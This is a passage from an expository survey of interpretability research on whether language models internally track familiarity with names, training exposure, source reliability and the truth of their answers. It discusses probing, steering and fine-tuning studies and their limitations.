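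Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, although a similar intervention had worked in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, which suggests that they found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

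### Familiar names and missing facts

The circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but can't recall the fact it needs. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. For Karpathy, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline, so recognising the name had evidently helped to switch off the default refusal.

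Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is less extreme, because the model probably used his connection with deep learning to make its guess. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model had stored the title of one of his papers but failed to retrieve it. In either case, the features labelled "known answer" were active even though the model couldn't retrieve a correct answer.

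The features in Gemma 2 have a similar limit. In the prompts that Ferrando and colleagues used to find them, the name comes before the relation, so the features have the same values whether the rest of the prompt is about a player's team or his birth date. They can indicate how likely the model is to know facts about the player in general, but not which facts it knows. The labels don't distinguish individual facts either, since any two correct answers are enough to label a name "known".

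A signal for a particular fact would have to appear later in the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues also searched at a token just before the answer for features that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best general feature in the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73. This feature also responds to text about undisclosed or undetermined information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

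*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four types of name, it used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The questions about people took the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." A probe at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model.

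Even a crude measure that needs no training labels worked well. It estimates how many neurons share the activity in a feed-forward layer:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The measure equals 10 when only ten neurons are active, all equally, and 1 when only one is active. The better of this measure and a closely related one reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 for athletes.

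The models' accuracy followed a different pattern. Brzezinka collected five answers about each famous athlete and had another model grade them.

| Parameters | Famous vs invented athletes, probe AUROC | All five answers right, strict grading | All five answers right, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
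| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict grading somewhat exaggerates the problem because it also marked answers wrong when a length limit had cut them off. Accuracy also rose with model size under lenient grading, whereas the familiarity signal was already close to perfect in the smallest model.

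Among the famous athletes, it was much harder to predict from the hidden states which answers would be wrong. The best result was an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but it was based on only nine athletes with unreliable answers. In the smallest model, the most evenly balanced comparison gave 0.58, which could be due to chance. With 42 athletes, the study could have missed a weak signal of accuracy, but not one as strong as the familiarity signal.

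Part of the familiarity signal may reflect how invented names look. Probes could separate obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably knew little about either group. The look of the names can't explain the whole result, because probes also separated famous real athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly.

A model may become familiar with a name before it learns facts about the entity, because text mentions the name more often than it states those facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared questions about the names of entities with questions about when they were founded. For obscure entities, models scored 0.30 on names and 0.26 on years. Greater prominence improved knowledge of names much more than knowledge of founding years. This fits the hypothesis that a model learns a fact only if that fact itself appears often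 enough in text. Models also made many confident errors about founding years, giving wrong answers to 37–47% of these questions, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals.

Models can also be wrong about whether they recognise a name. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognised 14–20% of invented names as specific people. Common first names and surnames could cause such errors if a model treats a name with familiar parts as the name of a person it knows. These figures come from the models' answers, so they don't show how the models' internal features responded.

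### Exposure and popularity

Ferrando and colleagues labelled names by whether the models could answer questions about them. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, based their labels on exposure instead. They studied the Pythia models, whose training set is public, and replaced real names with invented ones that sounded similar. In a search of the training set, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

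A probe at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked best just before the middle layers, close to where Ferrando and colleagues found their best features. The signals found using labels based on exposure and labels based on correct answers are thus in similar parts of the network. This is expected if both methods detect familiarity, but it doesn't prove that they detect the same thing.

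The Pythia models also made little use of this information when generating text. For an unfamiliar cyclist, a safe way to complete "was born in" would be "his hometown" or "a region in his country". Srinivas and colleagues found that the models strongly favoured specific places, even when the researchers provided correct general alternatives.

Familiarity may also be a matter of degree. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish names, grouped by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Probes separated real names from invented ones in all four model families. In the families with extensive training on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with a name's popularity. The average rank correlation between score and popularity (1 is a perfect match in order) ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 in these models, but was at most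 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models.

Two of the Polish models were made by training existing models further on Polish text, so each can be compared with the model it started from. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The models in each pair had the same architecture, size and tokens, so the additional text is the most likely cause. The finer distinctions between names therefore seem to depend on a model's training text, as they should if they reflect familiarity.

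Across names that range widely in popularity, familiarity helps predict whether an answer is right. The 11-billion-parameter Bielik model answered 6% of questions correctly for the least popular tenth of names and 68% for the most popular tenth, and the familiarity probe predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.76. The same kind of signal was much less useful among famous athletes alone. It can indicate that a model probably knows little about an obscure person, but it is much less useful for detecting a wrong detail about a famous one, such as a claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

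Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B along the average difference between its hidden states for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Moving the state towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving it towards "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often garbled the text. This supports Ferrando and colleagues' finding in a newer model and without a sparse autoencoder. The effect may be smaller for new names in normal use, because Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test and steered every token of the answer.

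A model can have a familiarity signal and still never decline to answer. Gemma 4 12B refused more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes could read familiarity from their hidden states. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in a wider set of models, where refusals generally fell as names became better known but some models always produced a confident biography.

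### Names and dates in longer answers

Several members of Ferrando's team extended this work from names in questions to the names, dates and citations that a model writes itself. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected long answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to mark which of these items were supported. They trained a probe to flag unsupported items as the model wrote them. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

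The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers inserted errors as a test, the labelling system caught about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items.

These probes probably detect more than familiarity with a name. A year such as 2002 is familiar to any model, but whether "born in 2002" is wrong depends on the person. The probes also identified many wrong answers to mathematics problems, although Obeso and colleagues had trained them only on names, dates and similar items. The probes read the hidden state near the end of the network, while the model is writing the answer. By then, the model has processed the name and the question, so the state can contain information about the answer that wasn't available when the model processed the name.

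## Traces of what was seen in training

A probe that separates Obama from Brenda Johnston could be detecting that training text mentioned Obama often, or that the model can answer questions about him. With real names, the two usually go together. To find out whether a model keeps a record of having seen a name, researchers need to control what it trains on and look for that record separately from its answers.

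Privacy researchers study a related problem called membership inference, or deciding whether a given text was in a model's training set. According to *AttenMIA* (2026), the clues can be in the model's confidence, its gradients (the weight changes that a text would cause) or its internal representations. An outsider can compute gradients for the text, but a model can't while answering a question, so it could use only a trace that appears in its hidden states.

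### The order of training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's hidden states reflect when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't draw on pretraining. In one example, the question is when "sjdhf" was born and the answer is "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each. The groups differed mainly in when the model saw them.

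The researchers then used a question they had left out of training, such as what the string means, and recorded the hidden state before the model answered. Averaging these states within each group gave six points, $c_1$ to $c_6$. The position of group $k$ on a line from the first group to the last is

$$t_k = \frac{c_k \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = c_6 - c_1.$$

They averaged $v$ over two training runs and four test questions. This choice of line almost guarantees that groups 1 and 6 will be far apart, so the order of the four groups in between is more informative. Those groups fell in the order of training in all four runs, including two that weren't used to define the line. Four points placed at random between the ends would be in the right order one time in 24. The earlier groups also fell in order along a line based on groups 5 and 6 alone, but a few were out of order along lines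 based on groups 1 and 2 or groups 2 and 3.

The averages lined up neatly, but the individual names overlapped a lot, so the researchers trained probes to tell two groups apart and tested them on names the probes hadn't seen. The probes distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, but did worse on neighbouring groups, especially early ones. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Accuracy was at chance, 50%, when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start.

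A model can also learn to report the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model can use the information in its own later computations, at least after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. The result doesn't show that a model uses the signal when it answers ordinary questions.

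### Recency, repetition or confidence

The researchers also saved a copy of the model after each stage and placed all six groups on the same line. Groups the model hadn't seen yet were at one end, and the group it had just seen was at the other. In the later copies, group 1 had moved back far enough to overlap with the unseen groups. A different line, based on the difference between seen and unseen groups, kept the seen groups separate from the unseen ones and still put the seen groups in order. The signal that distinguishes known from unknown names may therefore be part of a finer scale from "never seen" to "seen recently".

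The researchers repeated an earlier group as a seventh stage to check whether the scale reflects the first exposure or the latest. The group moved to the "recent" end, so the latest exposure matters more. Repetition matters too, because 15 passes over a group moved it further toward that end than five did.

But recency can't be the full explanation. When the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes over all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, yet the averages stayed in their original order. Probe accuracy for the first and last groups fell from over 90% to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes, and then levelled off. The researchers also doubt that the scale reflects the average time since all exposures, because in that case the signal should have kept fading.

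The origin of the scale is also unclear. The lines from separate training runs were roughly parallel, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. A model might benefit from tracking recency if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together in training. Pretraining data usually comes in random order, though, so the researchers find this explanation less plausible.

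The scale might instead measure how strongly the model remembers each group. To test this, the researchers chose examples for the probe so that both groups had the same mix of values on several sets of measures. These covered the size and spread of the hidden state, the scores for the next token (including their entropy), how well the model had predicted the earlier tokens (its loss on the prompt), and how much 20 sampled continuations varied. The researchers compared each resulting probe with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

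Matching the two groups on the length of their hidden states, or on confidence in the next token, made a further difference at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching them on sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions but left most of the signal. At one position, the two groups' hidden states had the same average length, and a probe still told the groups apart about 70% of the time.

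These controls rule out the simplest explanations, but they measured confidence on the test prompt, which asks what a random string means, not on the questions the model had trained on. A model could be equally unsure what "sjdhf" and an older string mean, and still remember the birth date for "sjdhf" better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves think the scale may reflect some form of confidence. A stronger test would compare old and recent strings for which the model answers questions equally well.

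The trace is also tied mostly to the name. In another experiment, the model trained on the same people in two stages, with different questions about them in each. Probes could identify which stage had included a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training. So a model might carry a clear trace of having recently seen Obama's name, but a much fainter one of having seen a sentence about his birthplace.

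### Facts that were seen but not learned

The best test of whether a signal reflects exposure or knowledge is to use facts that a model has seen but can't answer questions about. Suslov (2026) tried to predict the two separately in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*. The study used 2,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, city, street address, year of moving in and housemate. Suslov fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 156,000 questions and answers covering half of these people. By the end, the model correctly answered all 384 training questions sampled.

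A small network, the "Knowledge Expert", then used the model's hidden state at the end of a question to classify the question as shown (about people in the training data), unshown, or mixed (about one person of each kind). A second network, the "Decision Expert", used both that state and the one at the end of the reply to classify the reply as reliable, questionable, or lacking training evidence.

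The table gives the Knowledge Expert's accuracy on 2,000 test questions. Each range covers two ways of training the networks.

| Type of question | Shown | Unshown | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.5–70.1% | 73.5–74.5% | 49.5–52.5% |
| Open, such as "In what year was Ada Dalewood born?" | 44.2–50.9% | 52.8–60.2% | 23.3–28.7% |
| Yes or no | 82.9–83.5% | 81.0–83.7% | 66.0–68.9% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the yes-or-no questions, which state a claim, so the hidden state may reflect whether the name and the claimed fact belong together. On open questions, the better version of the network was right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering "shown". These are also the best test results from several runs, so they are probably a little high.

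The bigger problem is that there were almost no facts the model had seen but not learned. Suslov labelled a reply reliable if it was correct and concerned people in the training data. Replies to unshown questions counted as lacking training evidence, even if they were correct. Replies to mixed questions and wrong replies to shown ones counted as questionable. One control, an untrained network, labelled every reply reliable. That label was correct for 798 of the 800 shown questions, so the model had failed on only two of them.

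For the other 1,998 test questions, the reliability label follows from the exposure label. The experiment can't show whether the networks detected that the model had seen the facts or that it could reproduce them. The Decision Expert was more accurate (about 74%, compared with 67–68% for the Knowledge Expert), but this may be because it could also use the reply.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) produced the kind of case that Suslov's experiment lacks. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model ended up correctly answering only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%.

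They also tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. The share of the original increase that remained at the end is

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{learned}} - \ell_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{original}}$ is the value before any of this training, $\ell_{\text{learned}}$ the value just after the model learned the fact, and $\ell_{\text{end}}$ the value after all 20 facts. If the three values were −40, −10 and −19.3, for instance, $r$ would be 0.69.

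In 54 cases across three training runs, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. More than two-thirds of the wrong replies gave the newest fact instead. The median $r$ for these cases was also 0.69, so training had left a trace of the older facts even though the model could no longer answer questions about them. Part of the remaining increase could come from later training on similar statements, which may make any sentence of that kind more probable.

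In the terms used earlier, this looks like encoding without recall. It isn't yet a signal the model could use, because computing $r$ requires a comparison with the original model, and a fine-tuned model can't access its earlier weights. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether the forgotten facts could still be read from hidden states. An exposure probe could be trained on ordinary cases and tested on forgotten facts like these to show whether it detects more than the ability to answer.

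### Knowing when to stop

How much a model recalls may also show some sensitivity to what it has seen. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the diaries of invented people. Each person had one to eight entries, each in a separate training document. They then gave the models instructions such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order." An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none. Training included example answers for 90% of the people, and the test used people whose entries the model had seen only as separate documents.

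After training on 32,000 diaries, a 125-million-parameter OPT model got 92% of the test questions right. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model got 22%, and the smallest Flan-T5 model got 13%. A model that recalled every entry perfectly but stopped at random would score about 12.5%, because the eight diary lengths were equally common. This fits the finding that small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models in all three families were better at stopping in the right place.

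Flan-T5's main difficulty was collecting the right number of separate documents, not storing the text. When the researchers merged each person's entries into one document, all the Flan-T5 models scored almost perfectly.

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know about these people. That description is generous because the entries are numbered, so after writing Tom's fourth entry, a model only needs to detect whether there is a fifth. When the researchers supplied the second entry as the start of the answer, OPT and Pythia models continued with the third. The models may therefore be checking for another entry at each step rather than counting the entries in advance.

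Nothing in the fourth entry indicates that it is the last, so a model that reliably stops there must be sensitive to which entries the training data contained. But the successful models had memorised the entries, so the experiment doesn't separate having seen the text from having memorised it any better than Suslov's does. The models had also been trained on this exact task with thousands of other diaries, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary assistant could judge how much it knows about Obama.

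### Training models to name a source

A trace of exposure would be more useful if it included where the model had learned a fact. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require models to learn this, but researchers can add that requirement. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) created 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document its own identifier. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents, then taught it to cite sources using questions about half of them and tested it with questions about the other half.

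When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. The document identifiers contained the first three letters of people's surnames, which could have revealed the right document. With random eight-digit identifiers, the model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time, so most of its success didn't depend on surnames. The model couldn't invent sources because it was only allowed to output identifiers of real training documents.

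The position of the identifier made a large difference. Citation worked poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of the document. An identifier at the end taught the model to predict the source from the whole document, but a question involves only one fact. Citation worked when the identifier followed every sentence, or when the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. The training data also had to include each document with its sentences in several orders.

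Citing real documents is harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. When they only attached the titles to the text, 2.4% of the model's citations were correct on questions about the scientific papers, and the same percentage on questions about the fictional documents. Adding generated questions and answers that linked facts to sources in both directions raised these figures to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents.

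In a separate test on the fictional documents, a model trained repeatedly on text with titles attached named the right title 74.6% of the time when given the full document, but only 6% of the time when given just the question and its own answer. With the added questions and answers, the figures rose to 95.2% and 54.2%. A model can learn which title goes with a passage without being able to retrieve the title from a single fact, much as models memorised the invented biographies but couldn't answer questions about them.

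A citation of this kind has some of the value of a reason. A user can look up the document, and a model that could name the *New York Times* as its source for a claim about broccoli would have information that Goldman's Sally had forgotten. But the model gives its answer and then produces an identifier that training associated with the fact. It can do this without having consulted the source or judged its quality, and the same training would teach it to cite the *National Enquirer* just as readily.

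### Learning more from reliable sources

Judging a source requires some sensitivity to its record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether training can produce this sensitivity. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions that linked random aliases to famous people, along with questions about the aliases and their answers. Each definition began with one of two random tags, which represented two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to what "xyz" did was "Queen".

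The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without any questions that could show which ones to believe. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger when the researchers directly asked for the name behind an alias, and it disappeared when the tags in the first stage didn't predict which definitions would agree with the answers.

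So the model had learned to learn more from one source than from the other. The researchers found part of a possible mechanism in the gradients. For new definitions with the reliable tag, the weight changes from a definition and from its related questions pointed in more similar directions, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. But when asked for names, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit well with the idea of trust. The researchers can't explain this, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

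A model may learn more from a reliable source without keeping a record of which source it was. When the tag came before the alias, as in the main experiment, probes on the hidden states during a question couldn't detect which tag the alias had appeared with, or even whether the alias had been defined. The probes succeeded when the tag came between the alias and the person's name. The model learned more from the reliable source in both cases. A simple probe can miss information stored in a more complex form, so the failure doesn't prove that the model had no record of the tag.

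The effect of word order fits the reversal curse, since a tag that comes first is hard to retrieve from the alias that follows it. The same problem may help explain why Khalifa and colleagues got poor results with an identifier at the start of a document. Many web pages also put the site's name before the text, so the name may influence what a model learns without being easy to retrieve later.

In the main experiment, the model is in Sally's position. A reliabilist could count its belief as knowledge if the favoured source is accurate. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues defined reliability as agreement with other training text, so if the answers in the first stage had been false, the model would have learned to favour the source that agreed with them.

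Training on identifiers lets a model name a source without assessing it. Training on tags makes the model favour a source, though it may be unable to name it. Neither method therefore gives the model full grounds for a belief. For something closer to a reason, it would need to retrieve the source and adjust its confidence based on how accurate that source had been.

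## Whether internal signals track truth or only recall

A probe that flags a wrong birth date could be detecting that the date is false, or only that the model failed to recall one. When a model guesses, it is usually wrong, so either kind of probe would catch the error. But only a probe that detects falsehood would catch a false answer the model readily recalls, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

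### Early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that hidden states contain information about whether a statement is true. They ran 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, through two older models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small neural network to classify the sentences as true or false from the models' hidden states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't rely on what true sentences about a particular topic, such as animals, look like.

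A network trained on the models' hidden states to classify sentences as true or false averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. For OPT, accuracy ranged from 61% on sentences about animals to 81% on sentences about cities. The same kind of network reached only 54% with the hidden states of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences offered few clues to whether they were true. OPT itself also scored about 54% when the researchers showed it labelled examples and asked it to judge new sentences.

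For five of the topics, Azaria and Mitchell made the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A swap like this usually pairs a subject with a value that seldom appears near it in training text, so a probe could do well just by detecting a weak association. The false sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would be a harder test, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text.

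They also suggested that a model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" often explains that this is a misconception, so a model that registers the claim as false can predict the next words better. But this only explains why a model might represent which claims other texts correct, and it wouldn't apply to a falsehood that nobody corrects.

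Researchers still use the method. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how much knowledge a model has stored. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies it to altered versions of true and false statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on "superficial resemblance".

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied the models' own answers instead of prepared sentences. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a pretrained and a chat version, on ten datasets. Probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe there separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral's chat version and 0.83 for Llama's. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the scores were 0.76 and 0.77, which may reflect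 little more than how hard the question was.

Part of this signal is also visible in the output. The lowest token score within the answer reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. The hidden state added only 0.04 to the Llama result.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on datasets that included trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The probes rarely did better than the output scores alone, and the exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals and no universal one. A probe for truth in general should work equally well on every dataset, whereas these results would be expected if a probe detects whether a particular process, such as recall, has gone well.

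The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and tested whether other probes could distinguish each pattern from the rest. The probes identified questions that had produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. These results suggest that a consistent error leaves a much weaker signal in the hidden state than confusion does, although they don't measure how well a probe detects errors.

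### Right answers that models rarely give

Orgad and colleagues next used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of these questions. Accuracy also rose on questions where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer, because the probe sometimes chose the right answer that the model gave only occasionally.

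Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition of hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge of a question $q$ by how well some score $S$ ranks the possible answers:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and the bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher. Two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs, and ranking five of them correctly gives $K_q = 0.83$. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states ranks answers clearly better than any score based on its output probabilities.

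The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each generated 1,000 answers per question, and another model graded them. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the question together with a candidate answer. The external scores included the probability of the answer and the probability that the model would call it true. The probe ranked answers better than the external scores in all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

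For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. If a question had 100 distinct wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 1% of the time. But differences between a real record label and the odd names a model produces over 1,000 attempts might have helped the probe somewhat.

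Using the probe to choose the models' answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy would improve by another 40% if the models ever produced the right answers that the probe could recognise.

These results show that a hidden state can contain more information about the right answer than the model's output does. As in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model may benefit from seeing the right answer as a candidate. But the probe may be detecting a stored link between a book and its author, and the experiment doesn't show how the probe would behave if the model had learned the wrong author.

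### Errors that draw on real associations

Cheang and colleagues tested whether hidden states reflect truth or recall. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, each ending just before the fact to be completed, and took the model's most probable completion as its answer. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name.

To measure this, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and compared the model's probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$). The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written with the entropy $H$:

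$$JS(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives Chicago a 90% probability and another city 10%. If blocking the name reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If they only move to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.01 bits. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

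Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one in six of its errors were associated. The counts for Mistral 7B were similar.

Cheang and colleagues use Obama's supposed birth in Chicago as an example of an associated error. Their example of a right answer that draws on the same association is that he studied in Chicago. But he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so this is also an associated error, and it shows how natural such errors look. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about a paper by Andrej Karpathy may be another.

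Associated errors looked much like right answers inside the model. In every layer, the subject's hidden state had about the same average length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for associated errors as for right answers. For unassociated errors, the average length was smaller in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Attention also carried about as much information from the subject to the end of the prompt for associated errors as for right answers, and less for unassociated errors.

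This affected the state at the end of the prompt. In the early layers, these states were similar across prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two states point in the same direction). By layer 25, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among right answers and among associated errors, because information about each subject made the states differ more. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, because the model had little to add about the subject and its states still reflected mainly the shared wording of the prompts.

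Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of the mistakes on obscure subjects but 29% of those on popular ones. Users probably ask most about popular subjects.

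Cheang and colleagues then trained separate probes to tell right answers from each type of error. They also tested two simple signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
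| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, every signal scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones, where probability and popularity were no better than guessing. The last token's hidden state did somewhat better on associated errors, so it may contain a little information about truth that recall doesn't explain, but far too little to rely on.

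An overall score can hide this weakness. AUROC over a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the scores for each type. A probe that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score about 0.89 on Llama's mixture, which would make it look like a good detector of falsehood.

The researchers also tried to teach Llama to refuse when it was about to make a mistake. They trained one copy to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. On new prompts, this copy refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from right answers.

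Another copy, trained instead to refuse the prompts that led to associated errors, refused only 33% of new prompts of the same type. If the hidden states had contained a clear sign of falsehood, this training should have taught the model to act on it.

### How far the labels explain the result

Part of the overlap comes from the labelling method. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their strong dependence on attention to the subject, so the finding that this attention matters for them was expected. The cutoff adds to the problem because it was the average for right answers, and many right answers must fall below it. An associated error therefore depends on the subject more than a typical right answer does, while the unassociated group may include some errors that draw on a moderate association.

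Cheang and colleagues accept the point about attention but reply that other interventions independently validate their conclusion. They corrupted the hidden states of the subject, and separately those of the last token, and measured how much the output changed. It changed a lot for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

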